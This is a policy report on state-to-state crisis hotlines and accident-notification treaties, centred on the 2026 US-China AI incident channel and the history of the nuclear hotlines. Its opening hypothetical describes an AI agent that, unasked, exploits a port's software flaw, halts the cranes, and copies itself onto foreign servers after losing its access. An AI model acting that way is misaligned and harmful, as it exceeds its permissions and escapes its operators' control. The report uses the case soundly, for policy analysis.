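# Crisis hotlines and incident-sharing agreements between states for AI accidents

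## What an AI accident channel is for, and what the United States and China agreed in 2026

An AI accident channel lets one government quickly tell another that an AI system has malfunctioned or escaped its operators' control in a way that could cause harm abroad. Governments already have similar channels for nuclear weapons, reactor accidents, epidemics and cyberattacks. The idea is new for AI. In September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would set up an AI accident channel, and each government's announcement described the plan in a single sentence.

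Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot readily stop it.

### The stopped port

In a hypothetical case, a freight company in state A runs an AI agent, a program built on a frontier model that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The company tells the agent to cut waiting times for its customers' containers and gives it logins to several ports' booking systems. At a large container port in state B, the agent, without being asked to, uses a flaw in the port's software to reach the computers that assign cranes and yard space, and starts rearranging the queue. The port's software cannot handle the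 changes, and the cranes stop at about two in the morning. The company's engineers cancel the agent's access, but by then it has started copies of itself on rented servers in other countries, and two of the copies hold logins to other ports.

Officials in B see a fairly skilled intrusion into critical infrastructure, coming from network addresses in A and using valid accounts. The start of a deliberate attack would look much the same. B's officials will probably wait until morning if relations between the two states are calm, but if the two navies have spent the week shadowing each other, somebody will ask for military options before then. Attribution, the work of finding out who caused an incident and whether they meant it, usually takes longer than a night. The freight company could explain the intrusion in ten minutes, but B does not know which company to ask, and A's government may not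 know either.

A message from A to B could serve two different purposes. One is to stop B from misreading the event. A can send a short message explaining that the disruption came from a private company's software, that nobody in A's government ordered it, and that engineers are trying to stop it. This is worth doing even if the cranes are already moving again, but the message has to arrive before B's leaders commit to a response, and it has to reach someone they listen to. The hard part is getting them to believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message.

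The other job is to contain a danger that both states share. B's port engineers need to know which flaw the agent used, which accounts it holds and what its traffic looks like. So do the engineers at the next two ports, whether those are in B, in a third country or in A itself. Even close allies with no suspicion of each other would need to share this information. The message is long and technical, and is more useful to network defenders than to presidents. Sending it is also risky, because a description detailed enough for B to close the flaw could also let B's own hackers use it elsewhere until everyone has closed it.

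A channel that suits one of these jobs may suit the other badly. An assurance of innocence from A's leader to B's would not get the cranes moving again, while technical indicators sent between their cyber agencies would not tell B's defence ministry what A intended. Some of the most useful messages would go from B to A, asking whether the incident originated there.

Americans and Chinese have voiced both concerns in public. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the new AI dialogue with China as a way to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (Lawder and Freifeld, 2026). Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, had warned in May 2026 that a state could mistake a malfunctioning AI system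 for a deliberate attack. Xiao thought a sweeping framework between the two countries was unrealistic and recommended narrow steps, including communication mechanisms for AI incidents, according to a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

### Four instruments

Governments have at least four instruments to choose from, though people tend to call any of them a hotline. These instruments do different things on the night of the port accident.

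A hotline is a standing direct link between two governments for urgent messages. It does not have to be a telephone, and the best-known one, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, began with teleprinters. A hotline establishes how a message travels and where it arrives, but does not oblige either government to send one. B can use it to ask A about the cranes and A can reply, but neither breaks a promise by staying silent.

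The promise comes from a notification agreement, which sets out when one government must tell another that a particular accident has happened or is under way. This message is called an incident notification, and the condition that requires it is called a trigger. The agreement may also set a deadline and list the facts that the message must contain. If A and B had agreed that any AI system disrupting the other's infrastructure met the trigger, A would have to notify B that night. But A can only report what it knows, so the agreement is of little use unless the freight company tells A's government first.

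A standing consultation body is a group of officials from both sides who meet on a schedule to exchange routine information about risks, safeguards and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). It could not respond to a sudden emergency, but its members could agree in advance on what counts as disruption, test the hotline, and review what went wrong afterwards.

The remaining instrument, an incident database, is a searchable record of past accidents and near misses in a common format. It helps prevent later accidents but is of little use during one. If one had existed, a regulator in a third country might have noticed that the same agent software had overreached twice before at smaller ports.

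Any of the four can serve as a confidence-building measure, which is a modest step, often not legally binding, meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other. They also depend on one another. If the states have a hotline but no agreed trigger, a duty officer in A has to decide alone whether stopped cranes abroad justify a call to a rival power. With a trigger but no hotline, the notification may sit in an embassy's inbox until the working day begins.

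### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials had talked about AI on and off for more than two years before September 2026, but accidents came onto the agenda late. In November 2023 the two governments agreed that formal talks were needed, and in May 2024 their representatives met in Geneva for the first official bilateral dialogue on AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) describes the outcomes as modest. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement or cooperation project. American officials called the talks "candid and constructive" and Chinese officials called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Geopolitechs considers it a meaningful step that the two sides could discuss the subject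 calmly at all. That may be right, but the talks set up no contact that B's port officials could have called.

A more definite result followed in November 2024, when the two governments affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this result. The statement offers little to build on for an accident channel, beyond the fact that the two sides agreed. It sets out a shared principle for a decision that the states make themselves, while an accident channel has to deal with systems run mostly by private companies and events that no government decided on. Formal talks on AI risks then stopped and did not resume until 2026.

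They came back onto the agenda when President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Bessent said during the visit that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In the same interview, he called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China in AI, and said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments. His statement, published on the State Council's website as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), did not include an agenda.

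The American aim in May was to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. The port accident was a different problem, since it involved no theft or intent to harm. Several Chinese scholars, writing in the days around the summit, came closer to addressing accidents than Bessent did. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed that the two countries exchange safety-incident reports and set up mechanisms for crisis communication and early warning. Cai's conditions were that the United States not define assessment or compliance frameworks alone, and that security not become a pretext for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of researchers. Sun Chenghao, of the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, wanted the two countries to assess cross-border risks, including loss of control over AI agents. None of these scholars spoke for the Chinese government, but the idea of an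 incident channel had advocates in China four months before Washington made a proposal.

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they began about four months after it. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two sides planned to meet shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington but had not fixed dates. They met in the United States on the weekend of 19–20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. China's Ministry of Commerce described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

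*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the American side at those talks proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. This was a change of subject from May, since alerting a rival government to accidents means accepting that the two states, or at least their companies, may be the source of the danger.

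The proposal's wording also creates a problem in cases like the port. In the first hours, officials often do not know whether a software failure threatens national security. The stopped cranes are a commercial nuisance until B starts to suspect A, which makes them a security matter. Under a strict reading of the proposal, A would not have to warn B until B already suspected it, even though the warning was meant to prevent that suspicion.

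### One agreement, two texts

Xi and Trump held talks at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse". He added that AI must stay under human control. Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the phrase about misuse when summing up the visit, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Misuse and abuse are deliberate, unlike accidents. The word "incidents" first appears in the written outcomes of the visit.

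The United States and China published separate accounts of what they agreed, and there is no joint text. The Trump administration released a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. The Chinese government published its own list the next day, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh item. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese passages on AI one after the other, and they match almost clause for clause.

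| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| State of the dialogue | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject of the dialogue | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
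| The channel | agreed, for "SI incidents" | agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The difference in name drew the most attention. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", and that the White House said both sides had agreed to adopt the new term. The Chinese list does not use it. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability. On that reading, an "SI incident" would exclude many ordinary failures, very likely including a freight agent that jams a port. Probably nobody in Washington intends such a narrow reading, since Trump's term is a new label for the whole technology. But the two governments use different terms for something their officials are supposed to recognise quickly, and neither has supplied a definition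 that would prevent confusion.

The difference in verbs also matters a little. In the American version, the dialogue already existed in September, but Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two countries were still establishing it (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). The Chinese wording was therefore closer to the facts. Both texts record a decision to create a channel, and neither announces that it has opened. An exchange held in October would have met the American wording on timing but not the Chinese. Both texts call it the "next" exchange, presumably because the two governments count the September trade round as the first.

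Of the four instruments, the dialogue is closest to a standing consultation body and the channel to a hotline. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Neither text takes the form of a treaty, includes a duty to notify or mentions a shared record of incidents. Three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on crisis communications, noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

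The Chinese list adds, after its eight numbered items, that the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Washington and Beijing may therefore eventually have two lines that could carry news of an AI accident, one civilian and one military, and the published texts do not connect them. If the port in B also serves naval vessels, B's admirals and B's cyber agency could each ask A what happened and receive different answers.

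The agreement is thin, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, took its emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as a sign that the two governments want a stability that does not depend on their leaders getting along. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes his remark and describes the Chinese statement as light on details. American officials took care to limit what they had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Trump said in September that new guardrails were unwelcome if they put American leadership at risk. A voluntary channel fits easily within those limits. A trigger with a deadline would be more like a rule, and would probably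 meet more resistance in Washington.

### What neither text settles

At least five practical matters remain open. The port shows what each would mean for the people on duty.

- The trigger. Neither text defines an incident. The American proposal had at least the limit of a national security threat, and the published sentence lacks even that. In the port case the agent's first intrusion, the halt of the cranes and the discovery of the escaped copies are all plausible moments for a warning, and they may lie hours apart.
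- Staffing. Neither text names a point of contact, the office or official who sends and receives messages for a state. On the American side the Treasury led the negotiations, and on the Chinese side the talks ran through the trade mechanism. It does not follow that economic officials would pick up at two in the morning, and Chinese officials have in past crises left American calls on military lines unanswered.
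- The deadline. A could warn B after ten minutes or after ten days and keep to the published wording either way. For the purpose of preventing a misreading, only the first hours count for much.
- Content. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained what kind of notification each side would give the other. One line saying that an accident has occurred would qualify, and so would a full technical description of the flaw. The first might calm B's leaders, but B's engineers would need the second.
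- Follow-up. The texts do not provide for B to put questions to A, for A to send a second message when the facts change, or for the two to examine the accident together later. First reports of accidents are often wrong, so this gap may matter as much as the trigger.

Several think tanks have drafted answers to these points. The two governments had published none by the time Bessent spoke in November.

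### November 2026

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Washington also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, Bessent said. The speech presented the AI dialogue alongside the new boards for trade and investment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Bessent also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide.

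A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported Bessent's position that each government "should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models". This is the closest thing to a specification so far, since "serious" suggests a trigger and "prompt" suggests a deadline. But "should be able to" permits warnings without requiring them, so the two governments have still not moved from a hotline to a notification agreement.

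The phrase "its models" is also ambiguous. Suppose the freight company in A had built its agent on a model whose weights a laboratory in B had published for anyone to download. The agent would run on servers in A, under A's laws, but the model would come from B. Each government could in good faith regard the incident as the other's to report. This case is plausible because Chinese laboratories publish the strongest models of this open kind, and companies all over the world run them. EconoTimes also observed that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

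Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of 18–19 November. According to Lawder and Freifeld, Bessent said before the meeting that it would advance the dialogue.

As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether officials held the exchange due in November as a separate meeting from the leaders' talks. It is also unclear whether the incident channel has opened. The two presidents are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

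## Direct lines between nuclear powers

Washington and Beijing have not yet said whether their AI channel will connect leaders, duty officers or officials ranked between them. Washington and Moscow have run separate lines for leaders and duty officers for decades. Their hotline carries emergency messages between heads of state, and a second link has carried routine notices between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers since 1988.

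### Twelve hours in October

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering terms. Before the White House had finished its reply, a second, tougher message arrived, and President Kennedy's advisers had to guess what Moscow wanted. Both leaders ended up communicating through the news media because it was quicker, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history.

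The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling had proposed a direct line in 1958, but American soldiers and diplomats reportedly disliked the thought of a president talking to the Russians behind their backs. Negotiations moved quickly after the Cuban missile crisis. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), the United States put forward a working paper in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted the idea in April, and the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963. The link opened on 30 August. The working paper warned that in a crisis one side can easily mistake the other's accident or unauthorised act for a deliberate one. B's officials could make the same mistake about the stopped cranes.

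The memorandum dealt with equipment. Taylor and Bean (2022) point out in *Close Calls* that the memorandum neither required the governments to use the link nor set a strict protocol for its use, probably because both governments worried that a hotline might weaken their deterrent. A separate agreement in 1971 named some of the accidents that call for a message.

### Why text, and how it travels

The hotline has only ever carried text, although films and novels show the president with a red telephone. A written message gives the reader time to think and consult, whereas a person on the telephone has to answer at once and may say the wrong thing. Also, engineers in the 1960s could barely encrypt speech well enough for heads of state, and neither side would reveal the better methods of the 1970s, which were national secrets. The two presidents have a separate voice line, which seems to date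 from 1990, but they use it for routine calls that their staffs usually schedule in advance so that interpreters can attend.

Text was easier to protect. A cipher machine combined each message with a tape of random characters as long as the message itself, and the machine at the other end used an identical tape to decrypt it. Operators then destroyed the tapes. Nobody can break this encryption if the tapes stay secret and are never reused. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and sent them by courier to its embassy in the other capital, which delivered them to the terminal there. The machine was a Norwegian model sold commercially for about $1,000, so neither side had to reveal its own ciphers or trust the other's.

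Washington writes in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translates, to preserve the nuances of the original. At the Pentagon, an officer titled Presidential Translator reads each incoming message at sight to decide whether the president needs to hear it immediately. If not, the officer writes a rough translation, and State Department linguists later help produce the final one.

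Operators test the link every hour, Washington on the even hours and Moscow on the odd ones. They send poems, short stories and passages about nature or music, and avoid anything political. The tests also ensure that someone who can read the other language is awake at each end at any hour, but they ensure little about how a message is handled after it arrives. When the first Soviet crisis message came in June 1967, after nearly four years of hourly tests, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, discovered that the line ended in the Pentagon, not in the White House as he had assumed. He ordered a quick connection between the two.

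The hotline's hardware has changed several times. The original cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer each cut it by accident. The two governments agreed in 1971 to move to satellites, which took over in 1978. They added fax machines in the mid-1980s and switched off the teleprinters in 1988. The teleprinters had sent 66 words a minute, while a fax page took 6 to 15 seconds and could carry maps and photographs. Since January 2008 the hotline has been a secure computer link over satellite and fibre-optic cable, with e-mail for the leaders' messages and chat for the operators. Transmission is now close to instant, so nearly all the remaining delay comes from people reading, translating and deciding.

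### An office that never closes

The idea of a permanently staffed centre came from a working group around US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. In 1983 the group proposed centres that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident, stay in contact during acts of nuclear terrorism and discuss nuclear doctrine. The agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 15 September 1987 was much narrower, creating a secure channel for the notifications that other treaties require. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for the narrower scope, but *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports from the negotiations that the Soviet side insisted on it.

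The centres exchange formatted notifications. Negotiators agree in advance what facts each message must contain and in what form. When a missile moves or a test launch is due, an officer fills in the format and sends it, and an officer on the other side translates it and passes it to the agencies concerned. The notifications are in effect pre-authorised, so officers can send them without asking a minister. Staff can also send free-form messages about matters no treaty covers, but they rarely do, so these messages stand out.

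The American military runs the hotline's main US terminal in the Pentagon, under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When a real message arrives, the crew locks the doors and reports directly to the president. The US risk reduction centre is part of the State Department. In Moscow, civilians have staffed the hotline terminal and the Defence Ministry has run the centre, so American diplomats at the US centre write to Russian officers.

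On 11 September 2001, the military link in the Pentagon was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow that the United States had moved its forces to DEFCON 3, a raised state of readiness. He said the move was a response to the emergency at home and was "not directed at Russia".

Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare this with a failure in January 1995, when Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the Defence Ministry, and missile-warning crews took the launch for a possible attack. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases that control Russia's nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have prevented the scare,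 which is plausible because the centre is inside the Defence Ministry. The 2001 case is weaker evidence, because the whole world knew why American forces were on alert and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush to offer help. Moscow might well have read the situation correctly without the message.

Such a centre would suit the second job of an AI accident channel, containing a shared danger, better than a leaders' hotline. It could also help with the first job. A duty officer in A could send a standard notice that privately run software was disrupting B's port, without waiting for a president to approve the wording. But arms control formats describe things both sides have already agreed how to count, such as launchers and bombers, and no equivalent list exists for AI incidents.

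### What the centres still carry

In its first year the American centre exchanged about 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union. It later took on other agreements and partners, including a cyber link with Russia from 2013, and by 2023 it was serving 13 treaties and agreements with more than 50 partners. The centre's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov its traffic figures for 2017 to 2022. Added up, they come to roughly 6,600 messages in 2019 and 5,000 in 2022. The main categories were these:

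| Agreement | Received 2019 | Sent 2019 | Received 2022 | Sent 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian long-range nuclear forces) | 854 | 1,514 | 891 | 1,182 |
| Vienna Document (military activities in Europe) | 1,885 | 33 | 1,561 | 36 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | 974 | 50 | 844 | 55 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 915 | 89 | none listed | none listed |
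| Chemical Weapons Convention | 70 | 101 | 77 | 122 |
| Hague Code of Conduct (missile launches) | 13 | 31 | 66 | 114 |

Notifications under New START were the core of the traffic with Moscow, and they continued through the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. Yermakov, a researcher at the Primakov Institute in Moscow, puts the average at five or six a day. In February 2023, Russia suspended the treaty. Yermakov explains that the treaty required Russia to report where its bombers were while Ukraine was striking Russian airbases, apparently with American intelligence. Moscow had come to see a routine disclosure as helping an enemy choose targets. Governments could react the same way to an AI agreement that required them to describe their own software flaws to a rival.

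The United States kept sending its own New START notices until June 2023 in the hope that Russia would resume, but Russia did not. Before the suspension, the American centre had received more than 1,000 Russian messages a year. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) reports that by December 2023 officials expected less than 10% of the 2019 level. That suggests about a hundred messages a year, most of them notices of ballistic missile launches. No later count appears to be public. New START expired in February 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, reports that Russian officials still say they are committed to launch notices and nuclear crisis communication.

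The two centres are still staffed. In 2023 they were still testing the line every two hours, or more than 4,000 times a year, far more often than they were using it. Gottemoeller, a former US under secretary of state for arms control, told Hammer that Russia's willingness to keep the platform going was "one of the small positive signs" left. A staffed line that carries few messages can still deliver an emergency one, but officers on each side learn much less about the other's normal behaviour.

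Some members of Congress want to protect the American centre by writing it into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8086* (2026), introduced in March, would require the centre to operate 24 hours a day, always with at least one linguist on duty who can translate both Russian and Mandarin. The Mandarin requirement would be new. In 2020 the watch officers worked in English, Russian, German, French, Spanish and Italian, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*.

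### How leaders have used the hotline

Apart from tests, Washington first used the hotline in November 1963, to tell Moscow about the assassination of President Kennedy. The first crisis exchange came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson. Miller counts twenty messages over the six days of the war. Many explained the movements of the American and Soviet fleets, which were manoeuvring close to each other in the Mediterranean, and three concerned the USS Liberty, an American spy ship attacked during the war.

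The US government has declassified these messages, which carried both reassurances and threats. Johnson assured Kosygin that Washington was also trying to restrain Israel. Kosygin replied that Israel's actions did not match Johnson's words, and on 10 June he threatened military action, warning of "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, at least partly because Israel had taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at this one critical moment.

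The two leaders seem to have viewed the exchange more favourably. Simon and Simon report in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* that when the leaders met at Glassboro, New Jersey, later that month, Johnson praised Kosygin for starting the exchange and said it had eased the situation. But Simon and Simon also judge the hotline a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, because it can move faster than ordinary diplomacy. In 1967 leaders overlooked the results of a meeting between diplomats because news of the meeting travelled more slowly than the hotline messages.

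In later crises the Americans used the line to apply pressure. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message whose purpose, he wrote in his memoirs, was "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter claimed that his message about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was the toughest he sent in office. Neither message was meant to clear up a misunderstanding, though a plain threat can at least make the sender's position clear to the other side. Leaders also used the line during the Middle East war of 1973, the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974 and the Israeli invasion of Lebanon in 1982.

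The episode most like an AI accident is also the least well documented. On 28 December 1984, by one account, the Soviet Union used the hotline to tell Washington that a missile launched by mistake was heading towards Hamburg. The missile came down in Finland. The Australian defence scholar Desmond Ball brought the story into the academic literature. His source seems to have been a British tabloid, and little other evidence has surfaced, so the account is weak evidence.

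Nobody is known to have used the hotline on 9 November 1979, when American warning computers falsely showed a full Soviet missile attack, or in November 1983, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer led Soviet commanders to fear a real strike and raise their own readiness. Washington could hardly have offered reassurance in 1983, because it did not know how frightened Moscow was. American intelligence agencies worked that out in a review completed in 1990. Moscow could have asked, but a government that suspects a surprise attack has little reason to let the attacker know that it has noticed. B's leaders might reason the same way about the port.

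### Whether hotlines reduce the risk of war

*Call me, maybe?*, by Founders Pledge, which advises technology entrepreneurs on their charitable giving, is one of the few attempts to quantify this record. It classes 85.7% of the 1967 messages as crisis management, 4.8% as threats or escalation, and 9.5% as mixed or unclear. These percentages correspond to 18, one and two messages respectively, a total of 21, which is one more than Miller counted.

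These figures show what the senders were apparently trying to do in one crisis, but little about what the messages achieved. Each message counts equally, although one threat helped to set a fleet in motion and a dozen polite notes may have changed nothing. The 1967 crisis also may not be typical. It is the one for which the full exchange is public, whereas much of what outsiders know about 1971 and Afghanistan comes from the people who sent the messages. Neither government has published a full list of the occasions on which it used the link, so some successes and failures may still be secret.

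Nobody can know how the 1967 crisis would have gone without the hotline. Ball thought the exchange of 10 June may have helped prevent a superpower confrontation, while Miller reads the same messages as a dangerous escalation. Both readings fit the documents. Founders Pledge concludes that there is little empirical evidence and high uncertainty, which seems right. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who believe in the risk reduction centres, make a similar concession about them. They suggest measuring something more modest, such as how quickly officers translate a routine message and get it to the right agency. States could measure this from the first week of an AI channel.

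*Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022) is the closest thing to a dataset. It maps the known links between nuclear-armed states and marks which are active, but it does not compare crises with and without a hotline. Taylor and Bean list thirteen agreements made between 1966 and 2018. The spread of hotlines shows that governments like having them, but it is weak evidence that hotlines work, because they cost little and governments can present a new one as a summit achievement.

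Founders Pledge knew of no wargame that had tested the effect of having or losing a hotline, and it outlined such a game. Teams playing rival states would face the same nuclear crisis. The organisers would randomly give some teams a working channel and the rest a failed one, so that the second group could signal only through their actions. The difference in how often the two groups escalated would be a first estimate of the hotline's effect. Founders Pledge estimated that a game with 100 to 200 players would cost $25,000 to $50,000. The result might not carry over to leaders with real missiles, but it would add some data to a sixty-year-old argument based on anecdotes. The organisers could also run a version with an AI accident at the same time.

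### Lines that may fail in a war

Planners intended the hotline for managing a crisis, keeping a war limited and ending a war. The last two uses have never been tested, and there are good reasons to doubt that the equipment would work for them. Miller notes that researchers at Harvard doubted in 1983 that the hotline would survive more than a very small nuclear exchange. Ball wrote in 1991 that it "simply lacks sufficient survivability and endurance" for a nuclear war between the two powers. Its terminals are in or near likely targets. Ball's assessment predates the current equipment, and the details needed to confirm or update it are secret.

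Peacetime reliability is much better. The American satellite station for the hotline has a target of more than 99.97% availability, and the risk reduction centre in Washington has two back-up sites and both satellite and undersea cable connections. But a line can fail without being bombed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) classifies possible failures as operational, adversarial, accidental or institutional, and Founders Pledge's list includes cyber operations and solar flares.

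Leaders could use ordinary telephones instead of a hotline. In 2018, Donald Trump gave the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, a direct number so that they could call each other if there was a problem. Mobile phones have made the hotline's speed less of an advantage, but they have done less to make calls trustworthy, as the Institute for Security and Technology illustrates with a database of hoax calls between leaders. Phone networks may also be among the first things to fail in a war.

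Founders Pledge used a rough calculation to show why a sturdier hotline might be worth paying for. It assumed a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, with one million deaths in a limited war and one billion in an all-out war, and that one war in five becomes all-out. If a hotline that survived the opening attacks prevented one in every thousand of those escalations, the chance of escalation would fall from 20% to 19.98%. That would save about 2,000 lives a year on average (0.01 × 0.0002 × 999 million). The arithmetic is correct, but every input is a guess, including the one-in-a-thousand figure, because nobody has measured how often hotlines prevent escalation. A hotline could even increase expected deaths if it sometimes makes escalation more likely, as Miller believes it briefly did in 1967.

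The best-developed proposal for a more resilient link is CATALINK, from the Institute for Security and Technology and several partners. The Nautilus Institute, one of the partners, describes a voluntary system that would supplement existing hotlines, use as few components as possible, and resist jamming and forged messages. Its developers favour open-source technology that any government can inspect. As with the Norwegian cipher machine, rivals find it easier to share equipment that neither of them developed in secret. The design could also connect more than two governments at once. In June 2024 the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) was still making the case for a first channel between Washington, London and Paris, which are allies already in constant contact.

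An AI accident probably wouldn't destroy either capital, so an AI channel needs less protection against nuclear blasts than a nuclear hotline does, but more against intruders. If the freight company's agent had spread into the networks that carry A's official messages, B would have reason to doubt the line's security as well as A's explanation, so a simple system that shares nothing with those networks would be worth having.

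## Treaties that oblige states to report accidents

Five agreements oblige governments to report certain accidents, which a hotline does not. They are the closest models for the duty that the American and Chinese texts of September 2026 leave out. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to warn each other of accidents with nuclear weapons, and in 1972 to exchange information about dangerous encounters between their navies. India and Pakistan signed an agreement on nuclear weapons accidents in 2007. The other two agreements are open to all states. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from 1986 and mainly concerns reactors, nuclear fuel and radioactive waste. The International Health Regulations concern disease, and the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote them in 2005 and last amended them in 2024.

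### What the texts require

| Agreement | Trigger | Deadline | Required content | Recipient | Left out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | An incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, or unidentified objects or interference on missile-warning systems, if it could risk nuclear war; planned missile launches towards the other side | Immediately; launches in advance | Not specified | The other government, mainly by hotline | Other unexplained nuclear incidents (notice optional) | None |
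| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Incidents between the two navies; planned actions dangerous to ships or aircraft | Three to five days ahead for planned actions; none for incidents | Not specified | The other navy, through attachés | Submarine against submarine; territorial waters | None |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | An actual or likely radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | "Forthwith" | Nature, time and place; then details under eight headings | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Accidents at unlisted facilities and activities, such as those with nuclear weapons (notice optional) | None; disputes can go to court unless a state opts out |
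| Health Regulations, 2005, amended 2024 | Any case of four diseases; any event that meets two of four criteria | 24 hours after assessment | Laboratory results, source, cases, deaths, countermeasures | WHO | Events that meet fewer than two criteria (consultation encouraged) | None |
| India–Pakistan agreement, 2007 | A nuclear weapons accident that could spread fallout or risk nuclear war | Immediately | "Relevant information" | The other government, by hotline | Accidents with other weapons | None |

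None of the five sets a penalty. The IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) comes closest, by letting a state take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if talks have not settled it within a year. A state may opt out of this provision when it joins, as China did. The 2024 amendments to the Health Regulations set up an oversight committee but require it to be "non-adversarial, non-punitive", according to the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A state that hides an outbreak therefore risks little beyond damage to its reputation.

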